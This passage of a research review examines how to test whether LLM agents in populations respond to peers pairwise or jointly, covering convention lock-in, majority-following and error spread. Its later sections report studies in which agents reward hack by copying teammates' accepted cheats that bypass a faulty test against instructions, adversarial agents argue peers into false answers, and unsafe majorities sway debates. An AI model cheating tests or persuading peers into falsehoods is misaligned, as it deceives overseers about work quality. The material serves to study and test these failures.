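| Pairwise equation | 75–86% | 85–98% |

The researchers had not used any of the new networks for fitting. These were two kinds of regular grid and a set of networks with a different mathematical structure. Predicting all eight rounds from the first answers was less accurate, at 61–77% on random networks and 60–89% on the new ones. In a mixed community of 32 GPT-5.6-sol agents and 32 DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents, the equation predicted about 80% of next answers for mathematics and 82% for politics.

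This is good evidence that pairwise influence explains much of what these agents do, and that a tester needs to know which agents are connected. It does not rule out group effects, because El and colleagues did not test whether adding a group term improved the fit. Some of the remaining errors must be due to chance, since identical communities often ended differently when the researchers ran them again. The setting also makes a simple equation more likely to fit, because agents gave quick answers without reasoning and had no memory of earlier rounds. The equation does not include the content of the messages.

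### Adding group terms

El and colleagues' data are public, so a tester could add the missing term. Two friendly contacts are not enough to reveal a group effect if they have equal influence and the two answers work symmetrically, because a sum can always fit the three possible cases, in which both contacts are in favour, both are against, or they cancel out. With three friendly contacts, the tester can add γ*s*₁*s*₂*s*₃ to the log-odds and compare a unanimous trio with a two-to-one split. A unanimous trio in favour then contributes 3*A* + γ, while a two-to-one majority in favour contributes *A* − γ.

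| Rule with *A* = 1 and no prior leaning | Three in favour | Two in favour, one against |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, γ = 0 | 95% | 73% |
| Extra weight for unanimity, γ = 0.5 | 97% | 62% |
| Only the majority counts, γ = −1 | 88% | 88% |

All three rules predict that the agent will answer +1 in both situations, so they have the same accuracy. To distinguish them, the tester has to score the predicted probabilities, for example by counting the bits that each model leaves unpredicted, as in a description-length comparison. In the parity example, the best pairwise model gives the author's decision a probability of one half every time and leaves 1,000 bits unpredicted over 1,000 reviews, while a model with a term for the combination of the two reviewers leaves almost none.

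A fair comparison starts with a pairwise model that has the same memory and inputs as the group model, as Villegas and Meloni recommend. The tester then adds the group terms, fits both models to some of the runs, and scores them on the rest. The tester should hold out whole runs, because successive rounds of one discussion are so similar that a model could score well by memorising the discussion.

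The tester should also penalize complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, a common choice, adds a penalty of ½ log₂ *n* bits for each fitted number, where *n* is the number of observations. In a group of ten agents there are 90 possible influences of one agent on another, and 360 possible influences of two agents on a third. With 1,000 decisions per agent, the penalty is about 5 bits for each extra number, or about 1,800 bits for all 360. To justify them, the group model would have to save an average of at least 0.18 bits per decision over the 10,000 decisions. A single γ shared by all agents adds a penalty of less than 7 bits, so it makes a better first test.

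Finally, the tester can simulate many records from the fitted pairwise model and repeat the comparison on each. If the group model often outperforms the pairwise model by as much on these records, which contain no group effect, its advantage on the real record is weak evidence of such an effect.

### Which recorded groups matter

Lucas, Gallo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducibility of higher-order networks from dynamics*, also charge for complexity, but they test the record of who meets rather than the agents' responses. They imagine something diffusing through a hypergraph, like heat through a metal, and compare the flow through all the groups with the flow when they delete groups above a certain size. For each size limit they calculate

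cost = information lost by deleting the larger groups + complexity of what remains

The limit on group size with the lowest penalty is the largest size the record needs to include. The reducibility score is 1 if pairs are enough and 0 if every size is needed. In a primary school where researchers had recorded face-to-face groups of up to five people, the best limit was three. Going from five to three takes two of the three possible steps down to pairs, so the score was 0.67.

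Across 60 datasets, the scores covered the whole range. They were 0 for both email networks and all ten coauthorship networks, between 0 and 0.67 for face-to-face contacts, and 1 for tags on two online forums. Records in which small groups sit inside larger ones tended to be easier to reduce, because the larger groups add few new routes. Most of the datasets became irreducible when the diffusion ran for a long time.

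A score of 0 does not show that people or agents respond jointly, because the diffusion is linear, and linear influence within groups always reduces to weighted influence between pairs. The method also deletes large groups instead of replacing them with pairwise links, so an email network may score 0 because many people are connected only through large mailings. An operator of AI agents could use the method to check whether dropping large meetings from a log would distort a study of how messages travel, but not whether agents in those meetings respond to combinations of others.

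### False positives and how to recognise them

| Source of the false group effect | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Shared training gives agents the same blind spot | The agents make the same errors on the same inputs when they run alone |
| A shared signal, such as a score or new instructions, reaches everyone | Agents that never met change at the same time, and the group term shrinks once the model includes the signal |
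| The log combines several pairwise exchanges into one period | The group disappears when the analyst uses shorter periods |
| The population mixes agents or teams with different rates | The effect disappears within each type of agent or team |
| The pairwise model is too simple | The group term shrinks when ties can differ in strength or agents have memory |
| The analyst chose the scale after seeing the data | The effect appears on the probability scale but not on the declared log-odds scale |
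| The record is too short for the number of combinations | Shuffled records show similar synergy, and the estimate falls as the record grows |
| The analyst tested many groups | The significant trios differ from one run to the next |

Short records are a particular problem for information measures. Suppose three agents, each in one of two states, have no connection with a yes-or-no outcome. Over 20 rounds, the standard calculation will still give about 0.25 bits of information about the outcome for the three agents together and about 0.11 for any two of them. The third agent seems to add 0.14 bits because chance patterns are more likely with eight combinations of states than with four. Testing many groups makes this worse, since about six of 120 unrelated trios will look significant by chance at a 5% threshold.

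If the log contains the full prompt behind each decision, the tester can also apply the test of two peers, separately and together, to a real decision. The tester runs the same model many times on the logged prompt, and then on three versions in which neutral text replaces one peer's message, the other's, or both. If the agents share a blind spot, the answer should stay the same across all four prompts, since the agent would have made the same mistake without reading either message.

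## Judging the evidence on shared norms and lock-in

Most experiments on norms among AI agents use the *naming game*, in which agents meet only in pairs. At each step, the experimenter picks two agents at random, and each proposes a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. The game doesn't reward agreement across the whole population, so any lasting norm must come from these pair meetings.

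### How pairs of agents settle on a convention

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with 24 agents and ten letters as possible names. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings, with both players' choices and its own score, but did not mention that the agent belonged to a population. The models, all from 2023 or 2024, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

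With every model, the whole population came to use one letter, within 15 rounds for all but Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on one letter. Once a convention was in place, the agents kept to it indefinitely.

Some letters became the shared norm much more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias* and trace it in games with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. By its third meeting it chose M 56.3% of the time, because it treated mirror-image histories differently. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent played M next with probability 85%. After playing Q against M and then M against Q, it played Q next with probability only 45%. Each agent that leans towards M makes its partners more likely to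 meet M, so the small advantage grows.

These measurements also allow a rough version of the test that compares two peers separately and together. The table covers agents that opened with M.

| First partner's letter | Second partner's letter | Chance that the agent plays M next |
|---|---|---|
| M | M | 99.9% |
| Q | M | 84.8% |
| M | Q | 15.9% |
| Q | Q | 0.4% |

Changing the second partner's letter from Q to M raises the log-odds of playing M by 7.2 if the first partner played Q, and by 8.6 if the first partner played M. Because of rounding, the second figure could be anywhere from 8.2 to 9.3. The two partners' influences are therefore roughly additive on the log-odds scale, but the test doesn't fully isolate them because the agent's own second choice is also in its memory.

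The table also shows that after a match on M, a single partner who plays Q makes the agent switch 84% of the time. An agent with five matches in memory may be less likely to switch, but the norm seems to last mainly because partners keep repeating it.

### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had agreed on one letter and introduced committed agents, which always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or one agent in 48, to 67% with Llama 2. The share also depended on the convention, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker of two letters without any committed agents. For most models, the researchers counted only conversions within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded given more time.

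Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that in large populations where agents interact only in pairs, the critical mass no longer depends on population size, but it can be far higher for tipping in one direction than in the other.

A convention meets the definition of lock-in if it lasts indefinitely and only a large minority can overturn it. These populations reached that state through pairwise interactions between agents that remember their recent partners.

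### Why larger populations are more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how the outcome of the same game depends on the number of agents. They used QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and 11 pairs of words that carry social meaning. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers measured each model's probability of choosing either word for each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations. Running the models directly gave closely matching results.

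In populations of 24, a group's preference could differ from that of its members in three ways:

- **Amplified.** Single agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and populations settled on it more often than that lean would suggest.
- **Created.** GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but most populations settled on "African".
- **Reversed.** Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations tended to settle on "gay".

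The outcome also varied by model. When choosing between "her" and "his", populations of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference.

Collective bias grew with the population. For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the favoured word won as follows.

| Number of agents | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
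|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that settled on "African" | 60% | 72% | 98% | 100% |

Beyond a critical population size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. This size was two for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in populations of six or more. So a test with a few agents may produce a different norm from the one a full deployment would reach.

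None of this is evidence of group influence, because agents met in pairs at every population size. Population size alone can make an outcome almost certain. Suppose each agent's first choice is the favoured word with probability 55%, and pair meetings then spread whichever word was more common at the start. The favoured word wins 57% of the time with 3 agents, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001, because chance imbalances matter less in larger populations. Flint and colleagues describe a similar shift, in which early chance decides the winner in small populations but the models' consistent bias towards one word decides it in large ones.

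They explain the large-population limit with a mean-field equation. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after it meets an agent with memory *j*. Each term in the sum multiplies two shares because two agents meet. A model of three-way meetings would need products of three.

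The equation has a steady state for each word, in which every memory contains only that word. For most combinations of model and word pair, either the favoured word's state is the only stable one or both are stable. If both are stable, agents that start with empty memories end on the favoured word, but a large population that has already settled on the other word will stay there. Two stable outcomes are therefore possible even when agents meet only in pairs. The earlier argument that additive pairwise influence cannot produce them does not apply here, because it assumed agents without memory.

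Lock-in is not inevitable even in this game. Large Llama populations never agreed on "less" or "more" because, according to the equation, neither word's steady state is stable.

### When every agent sees the whole population

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents far more information. At each step, one agent read a list of all the others with their current choices, for example "k" or "z", and then chose again. The agents had no memory and earned no reward. The study, published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, covered ten Claude, GPT and Llama models, none newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

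Let *m* be the share of agents that choose the first option minus the share that choose the second. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The number β is the *majority force*. When β is zero, an agent chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always joins the majority. With β = 2 and a 60–40 split, *m* is 0.2 and the agent joins the majority with probability 69%.

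This curve, like the earlier S-shaped one with equal steps in log-odds, contains no group effect on the log-odds scale. The log-odds are 2β*m*, so in a population of *N* each other agent adds or subtracts about 2β/*N*, regardless of what the rest choose. A close fit does not rule out some joint influence, because De Marzo and colleagues did not test whether adding a term for combinations of agents would improve the fit.

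For most models, β fell as the population grew, and agreement became practically impossible beyond some population size. Near full agreement, a given agent dissents with probability of about e^(−2β). The expected number of dissenters among *N* agents is therefore about *N*e^(−2β), which stays below one only if β is above ½ ln *N*, or about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The largest population that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

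Larger populations agree on a more predictable word in the naming game, but in this experiment they may fail to agree at all. A naming-game agent reads about five meetings regardless of population size. Here the list each agent reads grows with the population, so population size and group size are the same number. De Marzo and colleagues found that longer lists did not make the models much worse at simple counting, so the weaker majority force is probably not just a counting failure. To separate the two sizes, a tester could keep 1,000 agents and show each one a random 30 of the others.

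### Persistence without memory

In a follow-up experiment, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested directly for lock-in. They gave nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. Models often favour one side, so the fitted rule has a bias *h*, and the log-odds become 2β(*m* + *h*).

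The researchers added stubborn agents that never changed their position, and later removed them. After the removal, the population kept the stubborn agents' position on one question but returned to its original position on renewable energy.

The earlier experiment on belief in temperature claims also found hysteresis, but the prompt told each agent its current belief. In this experiment, the agents had no memory and could not see their own current position. No agent could preserve a position by itself, so the rest of the population must have sustained it.

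The rule predicts when this can happen. A population can stay on the side that its members disfavour if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. Over 60% of the questions fell below it for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested this limit on 20 questions per model, starting with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. It correctly separated the questions on which populations stayed on that side from those on which they returned to the favoured one. They also found that more capable models follow the majority more closely, which could put more questions at risk of lock-in.

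### One rule and three ways of seeing others

The naming game and the full-list experiments produce lock-in in different ways, but a single rule can show how they are related. Suppose an agent follows De Marzo and colleagues' rule with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, so that it chooses option A with log-odds of 4(*m* + 0.1), where *m* is now the balance of opinion among the agents it has seen. An agent that sees an even split picks A with probability 60%. The table gives the lasting share of A in a large, evenly mixed population.

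| What the agent considers before it chooses | Everyone starts on B | Half start on A |
|---|---|---|
| One random agent, with no memory of others | 69% | 69% |
| The last five partners, each met separately | 6% | 98% |
| Everyone at once | 3% | 99% |

If agents consider one other agent at a time and remember nothing, B cannot lock in, because the chance of choosing A is a linear function of A's share, which allows only one steady state. If they remember five partners, the population stays on B unless more than about 29% of agents move to A. If they can see everyone, that threshold is about 40%.

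In all three rows, the others' separate influences add on the log-odds scale. Lock-in appears once an agent weighs several others' choices before acting, whether it remembers those choices or encounters them in a meeting. An operator might therefore break a bad norm by splitting a meeting into one-to-one conversations if the agents forget each conversation, but not if they remember them. The calculation holds the rule fixed, whereas a real model's majority force may change with the number of agents it reads about.

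In the first row, a population that starts on B takes about 34 rounds to reach an even split, and only 22% of its agents are on A after ten rounds. Testers who run a short trial could therefore mistake slow change for lock-in.

### Conventions that form in groups

*Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) presents a theoretical version of the naming game in which more than two agents can meet at once. Each agent knows one or more names. One member of a group says a name, and the group may then agree on it. Under the *unanimity rule*, agreement is possible only if every listener already knows the name. Under the *union rule*, one listener who knows it is enough. When agreement is possible, it happens with a fixed probability, called the acceptance rate. If the group agrees, every member forgets all other names; otherwise,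 any listeners who did not know the name learn it.

Suppose 20% of agents know a new name, and one of them says it. In a pair, agreement is possible 20% of the time. In a group of three, it is possible 4% of the time if both listeners must know the name (unanimity) and 36% of the time if at least one must (the union rule). The rule for reaching agreement can therefore matter more than group size.

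In simulations that applied the unanimity rule to contact data from a French high school, a single committed person among 327 converted everyone in about 95% of runs when the acceptance rate was about 34%, but the new name stayed with a small minority when the rate was 100%. If people are reluctant to drop old names, many come to know both, and the new name can spread unnoticed. At very low acceptance rates, the two names coexist.

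As groups grew from two to five, a small committed minority won across a narrower range of acceptance rates, but the range widened again in larger groups. Unanimity is harder to reach in a larger group but converts more members when it happens. A small minority could also win when everyone met in pairs, so the tiny critical mass comes mainly from agents' reluctance to drop old names, though group size affects the conditions under which it appears.

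No published study appears to have tested this theory with language-model agents. Iacopini and colleagues called for controlled experiments, and Ashery and colleagues left meetings of more than two agents to future work. The model may also need changes before it fits AI agents. The Llama 3.1 agents in the naming game changed letters after 97% of early mismatches, so they showed little of the reluctance to switch that lets a single dissenter win in the theory.

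### Simple or complex spread

Group meetings might seem necessary for lock-in if norms spread by complex contagion, which requires reinforcement from several contacts. In *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues (2026) asked whether norms spread this way or by simple contagion, where one contact is enough. They used a model of human societies without language models. Each agent copies a neighbour with a probability they call conformism, and otherwise compares the payoffs of the old and new norms. Agents get a higher payoff when they follow the same norm, and slightly more if it is the new one.

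The new norm began in a compact cluster of 10% of the population, and the researchers replaced more and more local links with random ones. Random links sped up the norm's spread when it had a large advantage and conformism was low, as in simple contagion. When the advantage was small and conformism high, a few random links helped but adding more slowed the spread, as expected in complex contagion.

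No agent in the model has a threshold or an explicit need for reinforcement, so a spread that looks complex cannot show that agents respond to combinations of others. Lorenzetti and colleagues warn against inferring the rule individual agents follow from the overall pattern. Conformity may help explain why some norms are hard to replace. In the model's more conformist populations, a new norm took longer to reach its critical mass, though it then took over faster.

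### An experiment to separate pair and group persistence

On present evidence, lock-in does not depend on group meetings. Agents with a short memory produce it in pairs, and majority-following in the two full-list studies can be described without any group effect on the log-odds scale. It is still unknown whether meeting several agents together makes a norm last longer than meeting the same agents separately. It might, since larger meetings moved small models towards the majority in the contact-matched experiment, but each of those meetings started afresh, so the experiment did not test how long a norm lasts.

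A direct test could use 60 agents whose memories carry over from round to round. In each round, the tester randomly divides them into 20 trios and runs one of three versions:

- **Together.** The three members share one chat, and each then chooses a name.
- **Separately.** Each trio holds three private conversations, and an agent chooses after both of its own.
- **Separately, with forgetting.** The conversations are the same, but the agent keeps no record of the first conversation, or of earlier rounds, when it chooses.

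Every agent meets the same number of others and makes the same number of choices in all three versions. Agents earn points for each partner they match, which keeps the rewards equal too. Once the population has settled on a norm, the tester adds stubborn agents that promote another, removes them after a fixed time, and follows the population for long enough to rule out slow change. The tester then compares how many stubborn agents each version needs to change the norm and how long the new norm lasts without them.

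| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The norm lasts equally long together and separately, but fades with forgetting | Memory of pair meetings sustains the norm |
| The norm lasts longer together, by as much as a pairwise rule fitted to the separate meetings predicts | Meeting together matters, but separate influences are enough to explain it |
| The norm lasts longer together than that rule predicts | Agents may respond jointly to the others present |
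| The norm lasts in all three versions | The latest partner is enough, or the model prefers the norm by itself |

A version without peers, like the one in the experiment on electric vehicle subsidies, would distinguish the two explanations of the last result.

The private conversations must not reveal what the rest of the population thinks, because a tally of opinions in the prompt would expose the pair to group influence. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), agents debated in pairs, with and without information about their neighbours' opinions. This information changed how the agents' opinions moved, and the size of the change varied by model.

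The tester could then repeat the shared chats, awarding points only when all three names match. This would resemble the unanimity rule and provide a first test of the theory of group conventions on AI agents. Comparing the results with those from the original shared chats would show how much of any change comes from the reward, since the agents would be meeting in the same trios.

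## Judging the evidence on spreading errors and rule-breaking

Suppose three agents all approve the same faulty code. One may have made the mistake and the others copied it. Two may have made it and together persuaded the third, which would have resisted either one alone. Or each may have made it independently because all three run on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques*, by Reid and colleagues, treats these as separate failure modes, called cascading reliability failures, conformity bias and monoculture collapse, respectively. Only the second explanation requires a group effect.

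When three agents make the same mistake on a piece of code, a tester can distinguish shared weakness, copying and reinforcement by giving the third agent that code alone, with one mistaken agent, and with two. If the third agent makes the mistake when working alone, it shares a weakness with the others. If it errs more often with one mistaken agent than alone, it is copying. If two mistaken agents raise its error rate by more than expected from their separate effects, they reinforce each other.

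### One cheat in a shared record

The largest experiments on copying are about reward hacking, or passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, each with a design registered in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Most of the agents used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

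Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if its code broke this rule to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong value for that one input. Agents in teams could open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so cheats appeared as accepted and honest work as rejected.

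Some cheating began without any copying. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the system would accept any program that passed the tests they could see. Among agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who did not read it. At the first-round rate, about five agents in a team of 16 would cheat at the same time, and an analyst with only a log of submissions could mistake this for contagion.

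Copying then had a much larger effect. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave partial protection:

- Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.
- An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file still cheated.

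An example of working code may be enough to produce much of the effect, whoever wrote it. When the same code appeared as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared as a teammate's work. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty file, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%.

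One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. This may not hold for other versions or settings, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave similar impossible tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and also found that models differ in how they respond to peers' behaviour.

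### What three cheats add to one

To find out whether cheats reinforce each other, we can compare Vaid's results with the formula for independent exposures.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three, if exposures are independent | Three, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | About 100% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | Nearly 100% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 89% | 68% |

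For gpt-5.6-terra, one accepted cheat lowers the share of agents that stay honest from 83% to 42%, or by a factor of 0.506. If three cheats acted independently, they would lower it to 0.83 × 0.506³, or about 11%, but 32% stayed honest. With 78 agents per condition, that gap is about three standard errors. If each cheat instead shifted the log-odds by the same amount, only about 2% would stay honest. These counts give no evidence on either scale that accepted cheats reinforce each other.

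The shortfall could come from saturation, since one cheat already shows working code and the agent learns little from further copies. It could also come from a mixed population of trials. Suppose gpt-5.6-terra never cheats in 32% of trials, perhaps because of the particular problem. In the remaining 68%, its rates would be 25% with no accepted cheat and 85% with one. If each accepted cheat had an independent effect, the agent would cheat in nearly all of those trials after seeing three, which would give the observed overall rate of 68%.

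The test is unlikely to detect reinforcement because one cheat is already so persuasive. For gpt-5.6-luna, one cheat leaves room for copying to rise by only four percentage points. A better test would use weaker examples. In Vaid's study, only 11 of 84 agents copied cheats written by the experimenters, compared with 48 of 84 for cheats written by agents, so a tester could show agents one, two or three of the experimenters' cheats.

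It is easier to test whether warnings act independently. In one experiment, agents saw unlabelled code from six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. If each warning independently stops the same share of would-be cheaters, the second should reduce the number from 12 to 12 × 12/61, or about 2. This matches the result, so the two warnings appear to act independently.

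Acceptance limits what a warning can achieve. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the file labelled the cheat accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. The evidence is unclear on whether acceptance weakens the warning or only raises the rate of cheating from which it starts. Vaid reports that a warning multiplied the odds of cheating by 0.14 after acceptance and by 0.04 otherwise, which suggests that acceptance weakens the warning. In one experiment without labels, however, a warning reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents, which multiplies the odds by 0.15. On that comparison, a warning reduces the odds by about the same factor with or without the label.

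### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one agent's cheating would spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without acceptance labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it was 12% after three rounds.

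Half of the design concerned clustering, or whether an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other. Cheating reached 26% of agents in clustered networks and 34% in networks with random links. If agents strictly needed reinforcement, cheating should have spread further in the clustered networks. But agents in the same network influence each other, so the comparison rests on a handful of networks rather than thousands of independent agents, and Vaid warns that it had little power to detect a difference. The result doesn't support a need for reinforcement, but it doesn't rule one out.

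Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. This comparison probably overstates the influence of neighbours. If some problems are easier to cheat on, agents working on them will cheat more and have more cheating neighbours, even if neighbours have no influence. The choice of problem clearly affected cheating, because all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

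Seeing teammates fail honestly can also lead agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty file. Vaid did not test the effect of seeing only one teammate fail, so the six failures may have influenced agents separately or jointly. Either way, an audit that shows agents only examples of cheating would miss this effect.

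### False claims in group discussions

Unlike a cheat, which gives an agent something to use, a false claim has to change the agent's answer. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, with zero, one or three adversaries arguing for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each agent that was not an adversary for its answer in a separate call hidden from its peers. They tested six models on three sets of questions.

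With no adversary, 0.6% of the other agents ended with the false answer. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. If each adversary had the same independent chance of persuading an agent by the end, three would have persuaded about 83%. Again, three sources had less effect than they would have had if they acted independently, although these are final outcomes after many exchanges and do not measure an agent's immediate response.

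Another result looks more like reinforcement but doesn't establish it. With three adversaries present, an agent's chance of switching to the false answer in a given round rose from 9% when no ordinary peer had switched to 66% when at least five had. The same rise would occur if each of five peers separately had an 18% chance of persuading the agent. The false answer is also more believable for some questions than others, and a believable answer will convert both an agent and its peers. To isolate the peers' influence, an experimenter would have to choose at random how many of them had switched.

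Much of this spread would not have shown up in a log of the discussion. With three adversaries, agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When Huang and colleagues asked agents for their own view rather than one based on the discussion, the agents repeated 86.4% of their false answers, so few of those answers were just summaries of what others had said.

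Pair tests gave a mixed picture of what happens in groups. When one adversary talked to a single agent, the agent ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time. On the same questions, one adversary in a group of ten converted 39.3% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Alone with one adversary | In a group of ten with one adversary |
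|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83% | 46% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 47% | 71% |

A pair test would overstate the risk for GPT-OSS-120B and understate it for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Each figure for an agent alone comes from only 30 questions, so moderate differences could be due to chance. Gemini's higher rate in groups may not be a group effect, because agents that have switched can pass the answer on to others one at a time.

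Majorities can also change a system's output without persuading anyone. *MADBench* is one such case.

The 2026 benchmark tested debates among five agents. When three of the five gave the same wrong answer, they changed the final output in 28.3% of cases, but at most 3.26% of the honest agents that had started with the right answer abandoned it. The attack therefore worked mainly through how the system combined the answers. A majority vote among five needs three matching answers, so the result depends on the agents' answers in combination, even if no individual agent responds to the others in combination.

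In *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026), agents discussed 700 cases in which one option was unsafe. After one round, they never adopted the unsafe option in a neutral discussion, but did so 91% of the time when a majority favoured it, 83% when its supporters expressed high confidence, and 54% when an authority backed it. How a view is presented can therefore matter nearly as much as how many agents hold it. In groups of five, the effect of an unsafe majority reached 100 percentage points, but a majority also exposes an agent to the view several separate times, so this does not show that its members acted jointly.

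### The number of adversaries or their share

*How does Adversarial Influence Scale in Multi-Agent Systems?* (Wu, Cekinmez and colleagues, 2026) examines how damage grows with the presence of adversaries in a group. Gu and colleagues cite it as finding that the adversaries' share of the group, not their number, predicts how often other agents defect. But Huang and colleagues describe it as linking the damage to both the share and the number.

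If an agent's behavior depends on the share of its peers who are adversaries, whether that counts as a group effect depends on what the tester compares. Suppose the agent's log-odds of defecting are −3 + 6 × that share, or −3 if it has no peers. A tester can remove an adversary and leave its seat empty, or replace it with an honest peer.

| Adversaries present | Chance of defecting if other seats are empty | Chance of defecting if honest peers fill them |
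|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| A only | 95% | 50% |
| B only | 95% | 50% |
| A and B | 95% | 95% |

When seats are left empty, each adversary alone adds 6 to the log-odds and the two together also add 6, so their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. When honest peers fill those seats, each adversary adds 3 and the two together add 6, so the same rule is exactly pairwise. If group size varies, the rule still counts as pairwise under a definition that lets weights change with group size, as under the mean rule in the contact-matched experiment, but it counts as a group effect if each agent's influence must stay the same whoever else is present.

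A misbehaving agent's share of the group cannot fully explain every kind of failure. In Vaid's experiment with six teammates, a single cheater was enough for 61 of 80 agents to cheat. Huang and colleagues' adversary wrote half of the messages in a pair and a tenth in a group of ten, but its average success was only about six points lower in the larger group.

Gu and colleagues tried to raise the number of opponents while keeping their ratio to allies fixed. Going from two opponents and one ally to six opponents and three allies shifted Granite's log-odds by a further 2.46 towards the opponents' side, and four other models moved by 0.24 to 0.75. However, the agent also counts as an ally, so the opponents' share of the meeting rose from 2/4 to 6/10. Comparing two opponents and one ally with four opponents and three allies would keep the share at one half.

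### Errors that travel through a pipeline

Agents often work in sequence, for example as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), each agent reads only the previous agent's text. The paper models an error's progress as a Markov process with four states, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. Tests of individual handoffs are enough to estimate such a model. If an error has a 90% chance of surviving each handoff, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five.

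Such tests may not be enough if agents can read more than the previous agent's output. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), each agent receives the original prompt and all earlier outputs. An agent may then see the same error in two places and trust it more than if it had seen it once. One of the paper's measures compares each agent's errors only with those of the agent just before it, so it cannot reveal this reinforcement.

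Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model networks in which an agent may read several others. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* relies on a particular error. The next value is

*s*ᵢ(next) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)[1 − Πⱼ(1 − β*s*ⱼ)]

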